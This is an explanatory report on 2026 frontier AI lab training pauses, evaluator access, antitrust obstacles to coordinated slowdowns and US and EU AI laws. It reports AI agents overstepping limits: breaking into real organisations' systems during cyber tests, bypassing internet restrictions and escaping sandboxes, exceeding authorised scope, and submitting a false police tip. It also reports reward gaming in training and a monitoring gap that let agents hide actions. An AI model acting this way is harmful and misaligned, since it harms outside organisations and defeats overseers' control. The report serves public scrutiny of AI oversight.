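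On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

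Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited group of organisations received it first, and ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers were to follow within days. The lasting restriction was on Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI initially gave only to a small group of testers.

These limits had some commercial drawbacks. OpenAI warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That left about one in twelve for the company's other safeguards to catch.

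OpenAI presented the launch as a triumph. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The company had restarted its largest training run only six days before.

### What Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. It had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access. The same day, it said it had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

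Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks it had also paused training on the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks on which models train). By the time of publication, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a training pause.

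The same post describes earlier decisions that may be better evidence of Anthropic's habits, because no public scandal prompted them. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again.

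Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and paused work on most new product features. Gizmodo notes that around the same time, the company said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

Commercial interest could explain much of this. A model that games its training is a worse product, and a thief who stole Anthropic's model weights would take its most valuable property. Sacks would say this is why the market works. But these precautions didn't prevent the incidents Anthropic reported in July, and Anthropic admits its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

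### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, this time during training. While trying to answer a difficult search question, it consulted an outside chatbot. The harm was slight, but the company had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

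In August, OpenAI said staff should halt an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. In September, the automatic stop failed and staff were confused about whether the run should have ended. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

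The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences to look for other gaps. It also said it would never resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was a particular run that the company abandoned, whereas Altman said only vaguely that OpenAI sometimes doesn't train a model.

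OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days after its test agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

The pause achieved something, but the results also cast doubt on OpenAI's decision to end its previous pause. The company had restarted its largest run in August because it believed its defences were ready. Within about a month, one agent had got past them and the company's own tests had found more weaknesses.

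### The models that OpenAI and Meta held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had delayed its latest model because of safety concerns from its researchers, The Korea Times reports. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra never tried to exceed its scope in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, so a good result for one model evidently does little to predict how the next will behave.

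OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than intended for a new Astra model, depending on the planned October date. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cyber requests, and that this was the first public model to reach "High" on OpenAI's measure of how much a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI had dropped one model over safety, but the replacement came closer to the kind of AI that worried the July signatories.

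Meta's delay of its agent Muse was one of the longest in the record. On 5 August the company also disclosed that another model, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into an outside organisation during a cyber evaluation. The testing company, Irregular, was also involved in the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July.

The table sets out what each company stopped and who was in a position to check.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Duration | Who could verify it |
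|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Part of a Mythos Preview training run | The run, from an earlier saved version | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training lost | Anthropic, which disclosed it on 31 August |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its main training environments | Repairs to existing environments | Flaws outpaced its reviewers | About a month | Anthropic, which disclosed it on 31 August |
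| April | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | Some partners had access to a later version, Mythos 5, by August | Cyber capabilities | No end date announced | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Some other research | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The same | Probably under six weeks | OpenAI |
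| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met stricter security rules | Early evidence of Critical cyber capabilities | Just under four weeks | OpenAI, which told the White House about the delay |
| From late July | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training | Break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Anthropic; outside testers for their own evaluations |
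| September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent reached the internet during training | 11 days | OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Concerns from its researchers | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Anyone could see the missing release, but not the test results |
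| Disclosed in September | Meta | Launch of Muse | Work on Muse's safety and security | Safety and security concerns | Several months | Meta |

By December 2026 the main training pauses were over. Anthropic had resumed most of its training by the end of August, and OpenAI's most capable models had been training again since 1 October. The clearest permanent losses were the model that OpenAI abandoned in September and the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

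### The case that self-restraint worked

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Between then and 1 October, its two broad pauses stopped a large part of its most important training for 25 of 73 days, about a third of the time. It also gave up a planned product, and no law required either decision.

Despite the competitive pressure that the July signatories described, OpenAI paused without an agreement. Anthropic soon paused some of its own work too, so it did not race ahead. In the two-lab example, a lab loses much less by waiting if its rival also waits. The timing was partly luck, though, because the labs had similar accidents within weeks of each other.

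Some of the decisions also came before anyone outside the company was hurt. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results, and its researchers' concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman may also have changed his mind about the danger, which a regulator can't easily make an executive do. Axios reported that he called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

### The case that it didn't

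Most of the training pauses followed an incident. Waiting for an incident before pausing works only if the first serious mistake is survivable, and people who fear losing control of AI worry that it won't be.

The pauses were also short compared with the leading labs' advantage. A complete 25-day stop at OpenAI would have used up only about a seventh of a six-month lead over China, the low end of Sacks's estimate, and OpenAI lost less than that because some work continued. The summer therefore shows that a leading lab will give up a small part of its lead for caution, which few people on either side would deny.

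Each company also chose what to pause and when to start again. OpenAI's September conditions were fairly clear, but the company itself judged whether it had met them. An outside assessor could have confirmed the repairs before training resumed.

Meanwhile, the labs kept releasing stronger models:

- On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, while some of its smaller training runs were still on hold.
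- By mid-November OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Sol on sale, a cheaper model with the same version number as the Astra it had shelved.
- By then Anthropic had moved from Claude Fable 5, which its customers were using in August, to Claude Fable 5.2.
- On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

A lab can fix a dangerous training system and still sell a finished model that it considers safe, so the releases don't prove that the pauses were insincere. But the public saw little sign that capabilities were advancing more slowly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published less than eleven weeks after the company launched what it called the world's most intelligent model, promises better results on demanding tasks.

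### What the public learned late

Outsiders learned about many of these events long after they happened. OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble in May, but the company didn't describe them publicly until 26 August. Anthropic waited until the end of August to reveal the discarded training from February. It also disclosed then that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

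By that date OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Only some of these cases are public. The Los Angeles Times describes agents meddling with targets ranging from US government websites to healthcare data.

A company can legitimately delay disclosure, because investigators need time to work out what happened, and announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it would help criminals. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Altman promised to be as open as possible, but said other companies must decide whether to disclose the flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems. Leaving the decision to those companies is fair to them, but it means outsiders can't count the incidents.

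On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that telling the government about such incidents was "not optional", although the accord it had signed with the labs ten days earlier was voluntary.

Outside investigators examined only part of what happened. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and the decisions about what to pause. In a separate pilot review, the two organisations found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when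 they published their findings on 22 October.

Politicians had to ask for basic facts. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta when it had detected its model's attack, when it had told the victim and whether there had been earlier cases. An aviation or nuclear regulator would expect a company to answer these questions routinely.

### What would tell the two readings apart

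The events of 2026 can't show how labs behave when nobody is watching. Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. By autumn OpenAI also faced lawsuits and a federal investigation, and it was preparing to sell shares. An executive might have paused training for purely financial reasons or out of sincere fear. Anthropic's decisions in February and April are more informative, but the public knows about them only because Anthropic later chose to describe them.

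They also don't show what a lab would do if caution meant losing its lead. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, was therefore still 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model. This is a single benchmark that OpenAI chose to publish, but it suggests that skipping GPT-6.1 Astra didn't leave the company far behind. The decision to skip it would have been much harder if Anthropic had been about to release something clearly better.

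Records of refused requests to pause would be especially useful. Suppose researchers at a lab asked executives to stop a training run or delay a release 12 times in a year, and the executives agreed three times. The public would hear about the three pauses but not the nine refusals, and might think the lab was careful. A lab whose executives agreed 11 times would deserve that reputation. Embedded evaluators could count the requests and the refusals, provided the lab didn't control what they published.

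Computing records would show how much a pause slowed a lab down. OpenAI gave up a great deal if its chips sat idle or ran safety tests for 25 days, but it may have lost very little if it moved them to another project that made its models more capable. The records would also show whether it trained faster afterwards to make up the lost time.

The clearest test would be whether a lab that found a danger before any public incident would stop work on the model, and not resume even after a rival released a better one. If several labs did this and outsiders could confirm it, Sacks's case would be much stronger. The employees would be right that labs can't set a safe pace on their own if labs paused only after public accidents and resumed whenever a rival got close.

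## Whether companies can slow down together without the state

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, neither knew whether its rivals would wait. An agreement among the labs might remove that uncertainty. If the labs face an assurance problem, in which each would hold back as long as the others did, they could promise one another to wait without needing a regulator.

An agreement among labs to slow down will hold only if it meets four conditions. The labs need a shared limit, precise enough for everyone to tell when a lab has exceeded it. They need a way to check that each lab is complying, since a lab can train a model in secret. A lab has to lose more than it gains by breaking the limit. And enough labs have to join that those outside can't overtake the members.

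### What Amodei proposed and who backed him

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

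He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models are strong enough, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want training to halt.

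His plan has three steps, which companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside assessors ongoing, "employee-like access". They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training.
2. **Coordination among companies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
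3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which it could bring in without anyone else's cooperation. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day, though *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes them as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Neither company's commitment limited how fast it could train models. Mark Zuckerberg soon rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

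Amodei would rather have a law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he says that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

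### What the labs would limit

"Slow down" is too vague to serve as a limit. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things the labs could restrict: the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but it is only an input. If researchers found a way to train equally good models with half the computing power, a lab could stay under a fixed cap and still train a model that would previously have needed twice as much.

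According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common gauge of pace. This is closer to what people care about, and labs already track it. But labs would have to test their models on the same text, and a model that had seen the text in training would get a misleadingly good score. A lab could also keep adding abilities through reinforcement learning without changing its initial training run.

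A checkpoint would tie the pace to safety instead. For instance, once a model could break into computers at a certain success rate, it would have to pass agreed alignment tests before the lab developed it further. Labs would wait only as long as the tests required. This seems the most sensible kind of limit, but it depends on reliable tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

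Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a newly trained model that advances the frontier cannot be used to develop future models for 14 days, except for safety research. If a lab produced such a model every ten weeks and would otherwise use each one immediately to develop the next, the rule would lengthen the cycle by at most a fifth. An evaluator could check compliance from usage records, so other labs could adopt the rule fairly easily.

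### Why rivals may not simply agree

Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep customers from leaving for the other. They agree to train half as often. Each saves $5 billion, and neither loses customers, because neither has a better model to offer. Subscribers pay the same price for models that improve half as fast. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, is meant to prevent deals like this by prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

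The two-lab example shows why a court would be suspicious of an agreement to hold back. Even if L is zero, so that neither lab expects to lose anything from harm, each gets 8 if both hold back and only 5 if both proceed. The labs would therefore want the agreement even if they faced no danger.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal without asking about their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court puts in the first category.

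A safety defense may not help labs much under the rule of reason either. A professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad. Labs that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

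Rivals can still write safety standards together, and often do. A standard for electrical wiring helps buyers identify safe products and leaves makers to compete on everything else. But the process has to be fair. In 1980, steel producers packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who helped keep plastic cable pipes out of its electrical code by four votes. The Supreme Court later refused to give the leading steel producer immunity from an antitrust suit.

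Labs could probably agree on how to test a model for hacking skills, or warn one another about an attack, without breaking antitrust law. A promise to release no model that fails a common test is riskier because it would keep some products off the market, though the labs could argue that it benefits buyers. A promise to wait six months between training runs looks most like a plain limit on output. Holland & Knight suggest that labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each set its own timetable. A law on joint research partly protects such ventures, but it is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research.

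Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the US government to mediate between the labs or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". David Sacks rejected the idea. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait "for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Altman is right about embedded evaluators, since each lab can invite them in on its own, but Amodei has the stronger argument about a joint limit on training.

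A waiver from the administration might not be enough, because customers could still sue even if federal officials promised not to prosecute. Blocking those suits generally takes an act of Congress. Congress has already passed a law that gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government, and medical suppliers coordinated under it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

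### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

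The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when the other executives publicly agreed with Amodei. They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*). Their position is close to Sacks's.

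The lawsuit was filed as a proposed class action, so a judge would have to approve it before the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. The companies had not responded publicly by the next day.

The claim looks weak on the public facts. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and the four executives who said the industry should slow down may not have promised one another anything. Altman's one specific promise was about evaluators. The subscribers' models also kept improving that autumn.

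Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and those who lose may still obtain executives' private messages during the case. A cautious company lawyer would tell her chief executive not to discuss the pace of training with a rival at all.

Competitors may still generally copy one another, as long as they don't agree to do so. OpenAI could read about Anthropic's 14-day wait and adopt the same rule, and Google could follow. But a lab that will wait only if its rivals do wants to tell them "we will wait if you do", which is much closer to proposing an agreement.

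### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access, but on quite different terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

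Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out in detail.

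| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues who work on risk | OpenAI approves staff in advance; before a substantive talk with anyone else, Apollo must involve OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
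| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risk, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff say | METR proposed that labs allow private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

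Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It points out that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human's.

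Even these limited terms are useful for an agreement on pace. METR now has access to both leading labs, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit without revealing secrets. Anthropic already requires some of the necessary separation. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. But to do this, METR would need to see every large training run at both companies, and OpenAI has given it a narrower assignment than METR had proposed.

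### Whether METR is independent

Sacks and other critics say METR is too close to Anthropic. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

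METR's answer covers direct payment but not personal ties or a shared outlook. Its published work is better evidence of its independence. METR found faults in Anthropic's risk report, and after a later METR investigation, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Sacks could answer that a report that AI is speeding up helps Anthropic campaign for a slowdown. However, thezvi notes that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration. Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Anthropic's control over what METR can publish is probably a bigger problem than METR's friendships.

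More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators to be independent. It says labs should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. On the same day, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. A consultancy with that much at stake seems more likely than METR to fail to meet the letter's conditions. Anthropic says that in the long run the money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

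Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Using several evaluators would make that less likely, but the labs would still choose them.

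### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the closest thing to an industry-wide agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang. Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

The six companies agreed to outside audits, oversight by a board committee, and internal controls to watch for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to keep models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal). None of these commitments limits how fast the companies train models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism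 and police yourselves."

Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. Two labs could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty.

A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". If a company falsely told customers it was complying, the FTC might treat that as deception, but a company could avoid the problem by saying little about its compliance.

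The signatories have since agreed on some dates, though it took pressure from the White House. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, they promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The public will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than most earlier promises allowed.

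### Penalties and holdouts

Labs can do much of the checking themselves, and they could probably adopt a common safety test under existing law. But without a government, they can't make a limit on pace binding or impose one on a lab that refuses to join.

Suppose breaking the limit would earn a lab $2 billion and evaluators would catch it 40% of the time. Cheating would be profitable on average unless the lab lost more than $5 billion when caught. Each lab could put down a deposit of that size and forfeit it if it broke the limit. But courts don't enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so a lab that cheated could refuse to give up its deposit.

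The other companies could not punish the cheat together either. Nvidia could badly damage a lab by refusing to sell it chips, but a joint refusal to deal with a competitor can itself be illegal. In the 1930s, American dress designers organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs, with fines for any member who broke it. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, partly because they had set themselves up as a private government for their trade.

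That leaves retaliation and bad publicity as ways to enforce an agreement. Retaliation means that the other labs start racing again, which hurts everyone. Bad publicity seems easy to endure. OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Altman had promised, and so far it has faced some critical articles.

How many labs need to join a pause depends on how long they intend it to last. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A short pause would therefore need only the leading American labs, but the extra year or two he hopes for would need either China's cooperation or a longer lead over Chinese labs.

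*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, but only governments can control exports.

Even the leading American companies have not visibly slowed down together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. Releases are a poor measure of training, though, and Hassabis and Altman may have meant something less than Amodei did. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, again without an agreement. By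 then he was asking Congress for a speed limit. He wrote, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

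## What outside rules would add and what they would cost

The speed limit that Dario Amodei wants from Congress would go much further than any AI law a US state has passed. Illinois, for example, will soon require labs to hire an outside auditor, but a lab could satisfy the auditor and still train models as fast as it liked. People often argue about "regulation" without distinguishing between these two kinds of rules.

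### Four kinds of rule

Disclosure rules make a lab publish how it tests for danger and tell officials when something goes wrong. The lab still makes every decision, but outsiders know more about what it does. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed their agents misbehaving, and the public heard about it three months later. A duty to report within days would have shortened that delay if the law counted the behaviour as an incident.

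An independent audit checks whether what a lab says is true. It can uncover broken promises that outsiders can't see, such as a skipped safety test, but it does little about vague promises, such as one to "consider" a pause.

Requiring approval before release takes the final decision away from the lab. An official who earns nothing from the release can weigh the harm to everyone, and may notice a risk the lab has underestimated. But a lab waiting for approval can keep using the model internally to build the next one, unless the rule also covers internal use.

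A limit on pace slows every lab under the same government at once, so a lab doesn't fall behind domestic rivals by slowing down. The limit could cap the computing power used for training, set a minimum wait between models, or halt one kind of training until a reliable safety test exists. It doesn't make any model safe by itself, because a lab could spend the extra time on marketing rather than safety.

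| Rule | Decision it reaches | Failure it could correct | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | What the lab tells others | Secrecy about dangers and accidents | Whether to train, use or release a model |
| Independent audit | Whether the lab can vouch for itself | Broken promises and skipped checks | How demanding the promises are |
| Approval before release | Whether customers get the model | Ignoring harm to other people; underestimating it | Training and, usually, internal use |
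| Limit on pace | How fast all covered labs advance | Racing because rivals are racing | Labs in other countries; how labs use the extra time |

In the two-lab example, L is a lab's own expected loss from harm. When L is 2.5, each lab will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and disclosure or an audit might create that trust. But when L is 1 and the labs choose only once, a lab does better by proceeding even if it knows its rival has stopped, so more information won't help. A penalty above 2 for proceeding would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

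### The laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

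The Commission can also run its own tests on a model and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is the strongest power over release in any of these laws, although a developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a lab could train a model in Texas, keep it from European customers and use it to build a successor.

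California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, developers must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before releasing it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets large developers confidentially submit summaries of the risks from internal use, and exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so officials may learn a good deal that the public doesn't.

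An attack like the one on Hugging Face may not count as a critical incident under California law. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California legislative analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that do harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

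SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 does not require a "kill switch" or set a fixed testing regime.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended Act uses the same core template as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

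Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds a yearly audit. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an independent third party to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They will have to show that their procedures work as intended, which Cooley (2026) describes as a shift from disclosure to verification. The law also requires developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

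| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
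| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
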